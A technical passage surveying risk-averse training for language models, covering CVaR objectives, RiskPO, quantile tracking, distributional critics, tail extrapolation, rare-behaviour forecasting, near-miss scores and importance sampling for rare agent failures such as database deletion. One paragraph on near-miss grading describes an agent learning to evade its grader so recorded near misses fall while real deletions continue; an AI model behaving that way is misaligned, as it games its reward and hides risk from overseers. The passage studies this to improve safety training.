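Here, i is the current update, M is the total number of updates, and ρ is the point in training at which the decline ends. The schedule adapts one that Greenberg and colleagues designed to get past the flat stretches of CVaR. In a comparison of settings, Chaudhary and colleagues used ρ = 0.95 and α from 0.2 to 0.4, so only the last 5% of updates used the smallest selection, which was still at least a fifth of the batch.

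Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, describe the objective of Risk-Averse RLHF as per-prompt CVaR, but the algorithm ranks completions of different prompts against one another, so the tail is pooled across prompts. With one completion per prompt, it selects mainly for difficult prompts. This fits the aim of Chaudhary and colleagues, who want the model to concentrate on hazardous prompts.

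The update also differs from the CVaR gradient, because keeping only tail rollouts gives the right gradient only if the baseline is the quantile. Risk-Averse RLHF instead uses PPO's value model, which it trains on the selected completions, so the baseline is closer to their typical return. In effect, the method is ordinary RLHF on batches with a growing share of the hardest prompts.

The table shows scores on the worst prompts in the test data, with higher scores being better. The models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone (IMDB) and online text without toxicity (Jigsaw and RealToxicityPrompts). GPT-2 had 117 million parameters and GPT-J had 6 billion.

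| Model and task | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-Averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IMDB | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| GPT-2, Jigsaw | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| GPT-2, RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |
| GPT-J, IMDB (one run) | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The ranges are standard deviations over three training runs. The toxicity results are clear, but the IMDB results for GPT-2 vary too much to establish the size of the gain from three runs. Fluency dropped slightly for GPT-2 on IMDB, where perplexity, a measure of how improbable a fixed sample of text is under a model, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

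These scores average over completions of the worst prompts, so they do not measure how bad the worst completions are. Liu and colleagues later measured this by training a 70-million-parameter model with Risk-Averse RLHF at several tail levels, sampling 64 responses per prompt, and averaging the 13 lowest scores. On a harmlessness task, this average was 8.48 after training at α = 0.1 and 5.57 after training at α = 0.9, which is close to ordinary RLHF. So selecting from a pooled tail also improved the tail within prompts, at least when that tail is defined as the worst fifth of responses.

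The cutoff comes from the current batch, so it does not lag behind the policy. But the method keeps no record of earlier batches, and a batch without a catastrophe provides no information about catastrophes.

### RiskPO

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *RiskPO*, apply a pooled tail objective to reasoning tasks with yes-or-no rewards. They argue that GRPO neglects the hardest questions, since a group of wrong answers has zero advantages. Their objective gives extra weight to the lowest scores and ignores the highest. If ν_u is the u-quantile of the score, it is

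(1+ω) ∫₀^α ν_u du + ∫_α^β ν_u du

In the main experiments, α = 0.2, β = 0.8 and ω = 0.5, so the weight is 1.5 for the worst 20% of outcomes, 1 for the middle 60%, and 0 for the best 20%. Rearranging the integrals gives β · CVaR_β + ωα · CVaR_α, a mixture of two CVaRs. This objective is only mildly risk-averse, because a very rare catastrophe counts 1.5 times as much as in the ordinary mean, compared with 20 times for CVaR at α = 0.05.

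For a single question, the reward of 0 or 1 is too coarse for this objective. Ren and colleagues therefore combine questions into bundles. They take five questions with 10 responses each, shuffle the responses to each question, and form 10 bundles that each contain one response to every question. Each response appears in exactly one bundle. The bundle's score is its number of correct answers, from 0 to 5, and all five responses get the same advantage. With q_α and q_β as the estimated quantiles of the bundle score, their formula simplifies to

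A = −max(q_β − score, 0) − ω · max(q_α − score, 0)

If the model solves each of the five questions half the time, the 20% quantile is 2 and the 80% quantile is 3, which gives the following advantages.

| Correct answers in the bundle | Probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | −4 |
| 1 | 16% | −2.5 |
| 2 | 31% | −1 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 50% | 0 |

A correct answer raises the advantage by 1.5 if at most one of the other four answers in the bundle is correct, by 1 if two are correct, and not at all if three or four are. A mistake therefore lowers the advantage most when at least three of the others are also wrong. Because this effect depends on the whole bundle, it is a poor measure of how bad any one response is.

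Bundling gives nonzero advantages to questions on which all responses are wrong, but these advantages help only if the model sometimes solves the question. If it never does, the bundle score depends only on the other four questions, so the advantage is unrelated to what the model wrote for this one. The updates for that question then average to zero and add only noise. If the model solves it occasionally, the negative advantages on average lower the probability of wrong answers, even in groups with no correct answer for comparison.

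The experiments used models with 1.5 billion parameters for mathematics and code, and one with 3 billion for geometry problems with images. The table compares first-attempt accuracy.

| Benchmarks | GRPO | RiskPO |
|---|---|---|
| Six difficult mathematics sets, average | 40.4% | 46.7% |
| Two easier mathematics sets, average | 66.6% | 68.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8% | 26.8% |
| Geometry3K (geometry with images) | 53.7% | 54.5% |

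Much of the gain in the first row comes from two olympiad-qualifying exams with 30 problems each. On each exam, RiskPO solved 10 problems and GRPO solved 6. Without these exams, the average gain falls from 6.2 to 2.7 points. DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, averaged 43.9% across all six sets.

Bundling accounts for much of the effect. On the easier mathematics tasks, average accuracy was 65.8% without bundles, 68.3% with bundles of five and 66.7% with bundles of ten. Without bundles, RiskPO was slightly worse than GRPO. We would expect this from the formula, because if the overall failure rate is between 20% and 80%, the quantiles of a yes-or-no reward are 0 and 1. Each failure then gets −1 and each success 0, which is the ordinary policy gradient with a baseline of 1. Ren and colleagues say accuracy declines with large bundles because the signal is diluted when many responses share one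 advantage.

RiskPO did best with a moderate emphasis on the tail, averaging 68.3% accuracy on the easier tasks. Accuracy fell to 67.2% without the extra weight on the lowest scores (ω = 0), to 67.9% with ω = 1, and to 66.9% when only the worst 10% of bundles had the extra weight instead of the worst 20%. These differences are small, and none of the experiments used a tail as small as the worst 5%.

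RiskPO also kept the model's answers more varied than GRPO did, whereas training on min@k would probably make them less varied. In RiskPO, the lowest scores come mainly from hard questions, where the model is often confidently wrong, so penalising those answers moves probability towards others. Ren and colleagues prove a version of this result assuming that the model's confidence is high at both ends of the reward distribution, which they confirmed approximately on their training questions.

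The experiments measure correct answers, not safety. The advantage would still reflect the severity of a catastrophe, because the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A response that loses a large L would give its bundle an advantage of about −1.5L. However, the four unrelated responses in the bundle would get the same advantage. Their contributions cancel on average, but they make the catastrophe's update about five times as variable if the five scores are similar in size. Bundling also doesn't change the number of catastrophes in the batch.

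### Tracking the quantile across updates

RiskPO carries its two quantile estimates over from one update to the next. For the lower one, the rule is

q_(k+1) = q_k + γ_k · (α − share of scores below q_k)

If more than a fraction α of the current scores are below the estimate, it moves down, and otherwise it moves up. Its average movement is zero where a fraction α of scores lie below it, which for a continuous score is the true quantile. This works for any group size, because the share of a sample below a fixed number is an unbiased estimate of the probability of falling below it. Given enough updates, the estimate can track a 5% quantile using only four rollouts at a time.

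A tracked threshold also keeps the CVaR gradient from vanishing in small groups. The threshold does not come from the current rollouts, so any rollout below it gets a nonzero weight, even in a group of 16. For a fixed threshold c, the average update is exactly the gradient of the threshold form φ(c). Because φ(c) is never higher than the true CVaR, training with an inaccurate threshold still optimizes a lower bound on CVaR.

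Ren and colleagues call for two learning rates, γ for the quantiles and η for the policy. Algorithms of this kind normally update the quantile estimate faster than the policy, so that the policy hardly changes while the estimate catches up. A high γ makes the estimate noisy and a low γ makes it lag. The table shows the trade-off for uniform rewards, α = 0.05 and 16 rollouts per update. In the last two columns, every reward rises or falls by 0.001 per update as the policy improves or deteriorates.

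| γ | Standard deviation with a fixed policy | Error while rewards rise | Error while rewards fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.01 too low | 0.01 too high |
| 0.03 | 0.0067 | 0.03 too low | 0.03 too high |
| 0.01 | 0.0039 | grows without limit | 0.1 too high |

Even the fastest tracker in the table is far less noisy than the lowest of 16 fresh rewards, which has a standard deviation of 0.055. The bottom row shows a weakness specific to small α. The estimate can rise by at most 0.05γ per update, when no reward is below it, but it can fall by up to 0.95γ. The lag is therefore most serious when training succeeds, because the threshold stays too low, fewer than 5% of rollouts fall below it, and the tail updates weaken or stop.

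The lag can be much longer when catastrophes are severe. Suppose 10% of rollouts lose 100 and the others get 0, so the 5% quantile is −100. If training then cuts the failure rate to 1%, the true quantile jumps to 0, but the tracked quantile rises by 0.04γ per update. With γ = 1, it takes 2,500 updates to reach 0. At first, each catastrophe has almost no weight because its reward is barely below the tracked quantile. A larger γ would shorten the delay but make the tracked quantile fluctuate more after reaching 0.

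Tracking each prompt separately would be slower still. Ren and colleagues train on about 17,000 mathematics questions. At 512 questions per update, each question comes up about once every 33 updates, so a tracker that needs ten visits to adjust would take about 330 updates. RiskPO avoids this delay by using the same two quantiles for all bundles, which also means its tail is pooled across bundles.

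A moving average has a similar trade-off. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), on hallucinations in models that process images and text, uses a moving average of its risk estimates to adjust the strength of a risk penalty. If the newest batch has a weight of 0.1, a moving average has the same variance as an average of 19 batches, but it lags a steady trend by nine updates. The paper also measures risk before removing groups with uniform results, because which groups remain depends on the policy, so an estimate from only those groups could change even if the risk did not.

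### Learning the threshold with a network

A network that predicts a threshold for each prompt can use data from similar prompts without pooling their rollouts into one tail. Liu and colleagues train such a network alongside the policy. It takes the prompt and the desired tail level and outputs the threshold c in the formula for φ_x(c). Each rollout above the threshold pushes the prediction up by one unit, and each rollout below it pushes it down by 1/α − 1 units, or 19 at α = 0.05. The rule matches RiskPO's tracker apart from a factor of 1/α, but updating the prediction for one prompt also changes the predictions for others.

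The policy and the network are both trained to maximise the average of φ_x(c) over prompts, so the threshold does not have to move faster than the policy. Liu and colleagues prove that training with equal learning rates for both converges to a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order improvement. Their gradient estimates are unbiased for this average at any group size. The average equals per-prompt CVaR only if the network outputs the best threshold for every prompt, so this result is consistent with the impossibility of an unbiased CVaR gradient.

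Their error bounds grow as 1/α², so moving from the worst 10% to the worst 5% quadruples them. The bounds also contain a term that shrinks only with more prompts, regardless of the number of rollouts per prompt. The experiments used 8 prompts with 32 rollouts each.

In most comparisons at a fixed tail level, this method had better CVaR than Risk-Averse RLHF. A single policy trained for five tail levels did almost as well as policies trained for each level separately. On the harmlessness task at α = 0.2, the single policy scored 8.54, and Risk-Averse RLHF trained at that level scored 8.58. The smallest tail level in training was 0.1, and the rewards were graded scores from classifiers, so every group contained relevant data. The results show that a learned threshold works for moderate tails, but the experiments did not test rare catastrophes.

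A shared network helps only if it can identify which prompts are alike. The threshold network of Liu and colleagues represents a prompt by the average of its token embeddings, the vectors that stand for individual tokens. This average ignores word order, so the network would predict the same threshold for "delete the backup, not the database" and "delete the database, not the backup". If an agent is reliable on one prompt and unsafe on the other, the predicted threshold would fall between the correct values for the two. A larger network could tell the prompts apart, but it would need failures on the dangerous one to learn how they differ.

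### Critics that predict the whole reward distribution

A distributional critic is a value model that predicts the distribution of returns, usually as a list of quantiles, instead of only their average. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) trains one for language models. At every token, three small output networks on top of a shared network each predict 200 quantiles, and the critic averages the three lists. Because all prompts share these networks, failures on one prompt can change the predicted tail for another.

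DVPO aims for nearly the opposite of avoiding catastrophes. Zhu and colleagues treat unusually low values as likely errors in the reward, so their training loss compresses the lower tail and widens the upper one. The policy update is not risk-averse either, because the method computes an advantage for each of 200 quantiles and then averages them. Since the calculation is linear, this gives the ordinary advantage based on the average prediction. *DFPO* (2026) also uses a fixed set of quantiles and computes an advantage for each. To optimise CVaR, a trainer would instead have to use the lowest quantiles to set the threshold for each prompt.

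An 8-billion-parameter model trained with DVPO on mathematics, using deliberately imperfect rewards, averaged 39.7% accuracy across seven mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 35.3% for GRPO and 34.7% for PPO. These averages do not show whether DVPO's predicted tails were accurate.

A critic with a fixed number of quantiles can miss rare catastrophes no matter how much data it is trained on. With 200 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest marks the worst 0.5% of outcomes. If a catastrophe gives a reward of −L with probability 0.001 and the reward is otherwise 0, the true value of all 200 quantiles is 0. A perfectly trained critic would then estimate CVaR as 0, but the true CVaR at α = 0.05 is −0.02L. The Huber loss, a smoothed error measure that DVPO uses, would shift the lowest quantile slightly, but the size of the shift doesn't depend on L once L is large.

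Representing this catastrophe would take at least 1,000 evenly spaced quantiles, and the lowest would depend on one rollout in a thousand. With so few failures to learn from, the critic would either overfit to those in the sample or smooth them away. Zhu and colleagues found a related problem with far fewer quantiles. When they trained on science questions, average accuracy over the seven benchmarks was 37.0% with 50 quantiles, 39.6% with 200 and 37.6% with 500. They attribute the decline beyond 200 to the critic fitting noise. A critic therefore cannot recover an unseen tail without an assumption about the tail's shape.

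Distributional critics also lag behind the policy, for the same reason a tracked quantile does. Each return above a predicted 5% quantile raises the prediction by a small step, and each return below it lowers the prediction by a step 19 times as large. After the policy stops a dangerous behavior, the critic can therefore keep predicting bad outcomes for many updates. If the policy develops a new behavior that fails only rarely, the critic will make the more dangerous error of predicting safe outcomes until failures appear in the sample.

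*Q♯* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the lag by learning the return distribution of a fixed reference policy, which it uses to guide the trained model. Because the reference policy doesn't change, all its rollouts remain valid data throughout training, and the estimate can keep improving. But the estimate covers only the reference policy's failures, so it would miss any that only the trained model produces.

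## Can the tail be extrapolated from milder outcomes?

Extrapolation can work if outcomes worsen gradually, because the moderately bad rollouts in a group then show how quickly rewards fall towards the worst ones. The trainer assumes a shape for the tail, fits it to those rollouts and computes the average of the worst outcomes from the fitted curve. If a catastrophe has no milder versions, the moderately bad rollouts carry no information about how likely it is.

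### Training for the best of 128 with fewer rollouts

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, apply extrapolation to the upper tail. Many systems generate N answers and return the highest-scoring one, so their developers want to raise the expected highest score among the N. Unbiased max@k estimators would need at least N rollouts per prompt during training. Li, Qian and Mou instead extrapolate from a much smaller group of G rollouts.

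They assume that the upper part of each prompt's reward distribution follows a normal curve. The mean and width of the curve may differ from prompt to prompt. They fit the best share h of the rollouts, with h = 0.25 in the experiments, and their theory requires the normal shape to hold over twice that share, which is the whole upper half. The fit uses three statistics: the threshold t where the best quarter begins, the mean μ of the rewards in that quarter, and their standard deviation σ. The expected best of N is then almost exactly

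μ + c·σ

where c depends only on N and h. For N = 128 and h = 0.25, c is about 2.7.

Differentiating this expression gives each rollout's weight in the policy gradient. A rollout below t gets zero, and one with reward R at or above t gets

(1/h) · [ (R − t) + (c/2σ) · ((R − μ)² − (t − μ)²) ]

The term R − t raises the mean of the best quarter, and the squared terms widen its spread, which also improves the best of N.

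### Converting the method to the lower tail

Changing the sign of every reward turns the best of N into the worst of N. The expected worst is then μ − c·σ, where t, μ and σ now describe the worst quarter, and a rollout at or below t gets the weight

(1/h) · [ (R − t) − (c/2σ) · ((R − μ)² − (t − μ)²) ]

The same formula works for CVaR with a different c, which is 1.6 for the worst 5% and 2.8 for the worst 1%.

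Suppose the four lowest of 16 rewards are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.325 and their standard deviation is 0.148, so the estimated worst of 128 is −0.07. If the grader's scale stops at 0, this value is impossible, but the method can still produce it because a normal curve has no lower limit. The weights on the four rollouts, from worst to best, are −2.3, +0.3, +0.5 and 0. The middle two get positive weights because their rewards lie near the mean of the four, so making them more likely narrows the spread.

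Li and colleagues set such wrong-signed weights to zero in training, then subtract the group average. In the example, this leaves only the worst rollout with a penalty. If rewards are normal, only about 7% of rollouts keep a nonzero weight before centring, or about one in a group of 16 and four in a group of 64. At G = 16, the practical method is therefore close to the leave-one-out rule that weights the worst rollout by its distance from the second-worst, and differs mainly in the size of the penalty.

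### Error bounds and debiasing

For sufficiently large groups, Li and colleagues prove that the bias of the unmodified gradient is at most a constant times √(log N)/G, and its variance at most a constant times (log N)/G. Raising N from 16 to 1,024 multiplies the bias bound by only 1.6 and the variance bound by 2.5, while an unbiased min@N estimator would need 64 times as many rollouts. The assumed normal shape makes this slow growth possible. The bounds do not cover the error if the tail has another shape, or the version with some weights set to zero.

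Li and colleagues construct a second estimator, Prefix-TEA, to reduce the bias. Suppose an estimate from n rollouts has a bias of b/n plus smaller terms. If we double the estimate from 64 rollouts and subtract the estimate from 32, the b/n terms cancel, because 2b/64 − b/32 = 0. For groups of 64, Prefix-TEA combines estimates from the first 40, 48, 56 and 64 rollouts, with weights of −1.83, −0.15, 1.04 and 1.94. These weights sum to one and cancel the 1/n term, which leaves a bias of order 1/G². The version in the proof also uses separate rollouts to estimate the tail statistics and to compute the gradient.

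The large weights of opposite sign amplify noise. In a simulation with normal rewards and 256 rollouts per prompt, debiasing reduced the bias from 0.021 to 0.015 but made the variance 48 times as large. With 512 rollouts per prompt, the debiased estimator was less accurate than the uncorrected one after averaging over 2,048 prompts, but more accurate after averaging over 65,536. Language-model training uses far fewer rollouts and prompts per update, so debiasing is unlikely to help.

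### What the experiments show

The main experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions, using 64 rollouts per prompt and a reward model as the grader. The table shows the reward on 250 new prompts.

| Training rule | Average answer | Best of 16 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction only | −1.13 | 8.40 | 12.15 |
| Group normalisation | 0.45 | 9.28 | 13.12 |
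| Best rollout weighted by its lead over the second-best | −1.45 | 8.55 | 12.51 |
| Extrapolated advantage | 0.58 | 9.88 | 13.72 |
| Extrapolated and debiased | 0.40 | 9.69 | 13.59 |

Extrapolation improved the best-of-128 score by 1.57 points over mean subtraction, but group normalisation alone achieved 0.98 of those points. Extrapolation also produced the best answers on average, so it improved the whole distribution, not just the tail. When another language model compared the selected answers, it preferred extrapolation to mean subtraction on 61% of prompts and to group normalisation on 54%, though the latter could be chance with 250 prompts. Extrapolation also raised the best-of-128 score over mean subtraction by 1.07 points on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and by 3.54 points on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

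With groups of 16, where the statistics come from four rollouts, the method still beat mean subtraction by 1.13 points for the best of 128 and 0.87 for the best of 512. Extrapolating further, by setting N to 512 in the formula instead of 128, reduced the gain in the best of 512 from 1.52 to 0.46 with 64 rollouts.

A separate test measured the cosine similarity between each rule's gradient and a reference gradient for the best of 128, computed from 512 saved answers per prompt. A similarity of 1 would mean that the two gradients had the same direction. At G = 16, the similarity was 0.50 for extrapolation, 0.44 for the rule based on the second-best rollout and 0.15 for mean subtraction. At G = 64, the values were 0.76, 0.60 and 0.18. Assuming a shape for the tail therefore added some information, and it added more in larger groups.

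Li and colleagues also checked the normal shape by plotting each prompt's rewards between the 80th and 99th percentiles against those of a normal curve. A straight line fitted well, with a median R² of 0.98, but this is weak evidence for the far tail because an exponential tail would give 0.99. Normal and exponential tails fitted to the same worst quarter of outcomes both put the 5% CVaR 1.6 of that quarter's standard deviations below its mean, but they put the 0.1% CVaR 4.3 and 5.5 standard deviations below it, respectively. The check also covered only high rewards, so it doesn't show that low rewards have a normal tail.

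### Fitting a generalised Pareto tail

Extreme value theory offers a more flexible shape. Choose a threshold u with a share h of outcomes below it, and call u − R the exceedance of an outcome with reward R below u. A limit theorem states that for nearly all common continuous distributions, the exceedances approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold moves further into the tail. The probability that an exceedance is larger than y is then

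(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is the scale of this distribution and ξ its shape. If ξ is negative, there is a worst possible outcome. At ξ = 0 the tail is exponential. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, in which extreme losses are much more common, and from ξ = 1 the average loss is infinite. For α below h and ξ below 1, the formula in Troop, converted to rewards, gives

CVaR_α = u − σ/(1−ξ) · [ 1 + ((h/α)^ξ − 1)/ξ ]

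with log(h/α) in place of the fraction if ξ is 0.

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, use this estimate in a training loop. At each step they choose a threshold, collect the exceedances, fit ξ and σ, and insert them into the formula. One test used 2,000 samples per step and a tail level of 0.2%, so only four samples per step were in the tail. Training reached the best policy faster with the fitted estimate than with the ordinary tail average, and the advantage was larger for heavier tails. In a financial hedging problem with 1,000 or 10,000 simulated episodes per step, the fitted estimate again did better, but neither method reached the optimum because both are biased in finite samples.

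Davar and colleagues choose among thresholds that put the worst 2% to 21% of the sample in the tail. With 1,000 episodes, that is 20 to 210 exceedances. A group of 64 rollouts would have about 1 to 13, and a group of 16 would have about 0 to 3.

So few exceedances leave the shape parameter ξ almost unknown. According to *Estimation of the shape parameter of a generalized Pareto distribution* (2012), the large-sample variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ is (1+ξ)²/k for k exceedances. The table below assumes that the true ξ is 0 and the threshold marks the worst quarter of outcomes. It shows how far from the threshold the estimated CVaR would be if the fitted ξ were one standard error too low or too high, even with the mean exceedance known exactly. Distances are in multiples of that mean.

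| Exceedances | Standard error of ξ | Distance to 5% CVaR (true value 2.6) | Distance to 1% CVaR (true value 4.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 2.0 to 3.7 | 2.5 to 10.4 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 2.1 to 3.4 | 2.7 to 8.2 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 2.3 to 3.1 | 3.0 to 6.6 |

The table may be too favourable, since it relies on a large-sample formula. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) finds bias in the shape estimate with 20 to 50 observations, even when the data follow the assumed distribution. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) also warns of large bias in small samples. *Elemental unbiased estimators for the Generalized Pareto tail* (2013) notes that the likelihood sometimes has no local maximum.

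Davar and colleagues got more stable results in their hedging problem by matching the mean and variance of the exceedances. The resulting estimate of ξ is always below 0.5, and its maximum is lower in small samples, at 0.33 for four exceedances and 0.44 for ten. The estimate therefore can't reach the values of ξ that correspond to a very heavy tail, however severe the observed losses are.

Troop corrects for the bias in the fitted parameters and for the gap between the generalised Pareto shape and the real tail. This allows a lower threshold, so the fit can use more of the data. However, the correction assumes continuous, heavy-tailed losses, and it is guaranteed to be unbiased only in the limit of large samples. Rewards with a fixed minimum cannot produce heavy-tailed losses, so the correction doesn't apply to a grader that scores from 0 to 1.

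In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) extend the approach to neural networks and train hedging policies for the worst 0.1% of outcomes. Policies trained with the fitted tail and with the plain tail average had the same mean loss on ordinary market paths, but on extreme paths their mean losses were 10.0 and 17.5, respectively. They tested sample sizes of 50,000 to 400,000 training paths and differentiated each loss directly with respect to the policy's parameters. A language-model trainer would have to use score-function gradients of the mean and variance instead, as Li and colleagues do.

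### A toxic answer and a deleted database

A toxicity score is a plausible case for extrapolation, because answers can range from slightly rude to abusive, and the mildly toxic ones may share wording and attitudes with the worst. This similarity matters for the gradient as well as the estimate, because extrapolation only reweights sampled rollouts. Penalising rude answers reduces abuse only if both come from the same tendencies in the model.

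If scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the worst of 128 rollouts averages −2.6. The worst of 16 averages −1.8, and extrapolating from the worst four gives about −2.2, with more noise. For the 5% CVaR, which is −2.1, both methods average about −1.8. Extrapolation is therefore more useful for outcomes much rarer than 1 in 16. It would fail for toxicity too if the model occasionally switched from polite answers to abuse with nothing in between.

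A deleted database is such an abrupt case. Suppose an agent's ordinary scores have the same normal distribution, but one rollout in a thousand deletes a database and scores −100. The distribution of ordinary scores doesn't depend on the deletion probability p, so only the number of deletions in the sample helps estimate p. Nearly all groups of 16 have no deletions, and in those groups the fitted 5% CVaR averages about −1.8, whether p is 0.001 or zero. The true CVaR at p = 0.001 is −4.0. A group with one deletion gives a fitted CVaR of about −95.

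Even with unlimited rollouts, the normal-tail formula gives −11.7, nearly three times the true loss, because it fits a wide, smooth tail to a few extreme values. A goodness-of-fit test offers little protection, since groups without a deletion would look normally distributed. Li and colleagues leave rewards of 0 and 1 to future work.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from its probability

A yes-or-no outcome may still have an underlying continuous quantity. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful output. When that output is a known piece of text, they can compute this probability from the model's token probabilities without having to sample the text.

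The method converts each probability q to a score, −log(−log q), and takes the ten highest scores among 100 to 1,000 test prompts. Extreme value theory suggests that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. The method fits a line to the ten scores and extends it to predict the score of the most dangerous prompt among 10,000 to 90,000.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual highest probability. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler forecast that assumed normally distributed scores. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is useful as a warning but too coarse for comparing similar policies.

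Jones and colleagues extrapolate across prompts, so their method doesn't estimate the reward tail of a single prompt. A trainer could still use their underlying measurement to compute how likely the agent is to issue a known deletion command at a given point in an episode. That would detect a one-in-a-million risk without a million rollouts. But it would miss other commands with the same effect, and someone would have to identify the dangerous moment in advance.

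### Near-miss scores

Another way to restore the link between milder outcomes and the tail is to grade how close each rollout came to disaster. Suppose 10% of an agent's rollouts obtain permission to delete the live database, 1% write a deletion command, and 0.1% run it. A group of 16 rollouts has an 81% chance of including at least one that obtains permission, a 15% chance of including one that writes the command, and only a 1.6% chance of including one that runs it. A trainer who observes the first two rates over many groups and assumes that the next step is again ten times rarer would forecast that 0.1% of rollouts delete the database.

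The forecast's accuracy depends on the assumption about the unobserved step, because the same near misses can be consistent with very different risks. If a confirmation prompt stops 99 of every 100 commands, the true rate is 0.01%, whereas if nothing stops them, it is 1%.

The extrapolation also depends on the scores assigned to the steps. With scores of 1, 2 and 3, an exponential tail fitted to the first two rates predicts a 0.1% rate of deletions. If the grader scores a deletion 4 instead of 3, the same fit predicts 0.01%, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. A severity scale used for extrapolation therefore needs evidence about how often one step leads to the next, not just a ranking from mild to severe.

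A badly chosen score can also train the wrong behaviour. A careful agent may do a dry run that lists what a command would delete. A grader that looks for deletion commands could count this as a near miss, and training would then discourage dry runs, which help prevent accidents. If the agent learns to evade the grader instead of avoiding deletions, the grader records fewer near misses and the forecast deletion rate falls, but the actual rate stays the same.

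Graded scores for near-successes raise a similar issue. In a maze task, *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives failed rollouts partial credit for ending closer to the goal. Partial credit can distinguish between rollouts in a group of 16 even when all of them fail, but it would be misleading if a dead end lay next to the goal.

The trainer can check a near-miss score only by comparing it with actual catastrophes, which are rare in ordinary rollouts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gets harmful outputs by sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of the model.

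## Can training sample the failures on purpose?

A trainer can fill a small group with failures by drawing the rollouts from a different distribution, then weighting each rollout to correct for the change. The correction is exact when failures depend on conditions that the trainer controls, such as whether a database has a backup. When failures come from the policy's unlikely choices, a second model has to learn to produce them, and training still misses any kind of failure that the second model doesn't produce.

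### Raising the failure rate and correcting for it

In importance sampling, the trainer draws rollouts from a proposal q instead of the policy π and multiplies whatever each rollout contributes by

w(y) = π(y|x) / q(y|x)

A rollout that the proposal makes ten times as likely gets a tenth of the weight, so the weighted average equals the average under the policy. This holds for any quantity, as long as the proposal gives some probability to every rollout that contributes to its average.

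Suppose the policy fails with probability 0.001 and the proposal with probability 0.5, and the two differ in no other way. Each failure has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and every other rollout has weight 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. A group of 16 rollouts from the proposal contains eight failures on average. The weighted estimate of the failure probability is correct on average, with a standard error of 25% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 16,000 rollouts to be as accurate.

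The same weights correct the CVaR gradient. To estimate the α-quantile, Tamar and colleagues sort the rollouts from worst to best and add up their weights instead of counting them. Eight failures with a weight of 0.002 each make up 0.1% of the distribution, and the next rollout takes the total past 5%, so the threshold is correctly set at the ordinary reward of 0. If a failure has reward −L, its coefficient in the gradient is −0.002L/0.8 = −0.0025L. With 16 ordinary rollouts, the standard estimate would be zero.

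### Weights over long rollouts

A language model writes one token at a time, so the weight of a rollout is the product of the probability ratios at all its tokens, and small differences compound. Suppose the policy chooses between two options with equal probability at each token, while the proposal picks one of them 51% or 60% of the time. As rollouts get longer, the average weight stays at 1, but most weights shrink towards zero and a few become very large. The table uses the average squared weight to estimate roughly how many rollouts from the proposal are as informative as one from the policy.

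| Length of rollout | Proposal picks one option 51% of the time | Proposal picks one option 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.04 | 59 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1.5 | 5 × 10^17 |
| 10,000 tokens | 55 | 10^177 |

With a 60% preference, a typical rollout of 1,000 tokens has a weight of about two billionths. A group of 16 such rollouts provides almost no information about the policy, and its estimate usually depends on whichever rollout happens to have the largest weight.

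The weights only degenerate like this if the proposal differs from the policy in ways unrelated to failure. Under an ideal proposal for CVaR, which draws only from the worst fraction α of outcomes, every rollout has the same weight, α. A trainer can get closer to this ideal by changing only a few tokens, for example by inserting a known deletion command at one point in half of the episodes and letting the policy write everything else. The ratio is then 1 at all other tokens, and the weight depends only on how likely the policy was to issue the command on its own.

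### What self-normalising costs

Sometimes the trainer can compute the weights only up to an unknown constant. The usual solution is to divide each weight by the sum of the weights in the group, so that they add up to one. The resulting self-normalised estimate also stays within the range of the sampled rewards, but it is biased in small groups.

In the example with a proposal that fails half the time, self-normalising raises the average estimate of the failure probability by 17% in groups of 16. In groups of 5, the average estimate is 3.3% instead of 0.1%, because all five rollouts are failures in one group out of 32. Each failure's weight of 0.002 reflects how rare it is, but dividing by the sum of the weights raises it to 0.2, and the estimated failure probability becomes 100%. Averaging over more groups does not remove this bias or that of the plug-in CVaR.

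### When the environment makes failure rare

The chance of a catastrophe is often the product of two probabilities. If one database in 100 has no backup, and the agent carelessly deletes one database in 10, data loss occurs in one episode in 1,000. The trainer can remove the backup in every training episode, which raises the failure rate to one in 10. The chance that a group of 16 includes a failure rises from 1.6% to 81%. Removing backups makes no difference if every database already lacks one and the agent deletes one in 1,000.

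Correcting for changed conditions is much easier than correcting for changed tokens. The same policy writes the response in training and in normal use, so its token probabilities cancel out of the weight. The weight is then the probability of the conditions in normal use divided by their probability in training. A missing backup contributes only one ratio, however long the episode is. But the trainer needs to know how common the condition is in normal use. If the true frequency is one in 1,000 and the trainer assumes one in 100, the weighted training overstates the danger tenfold.

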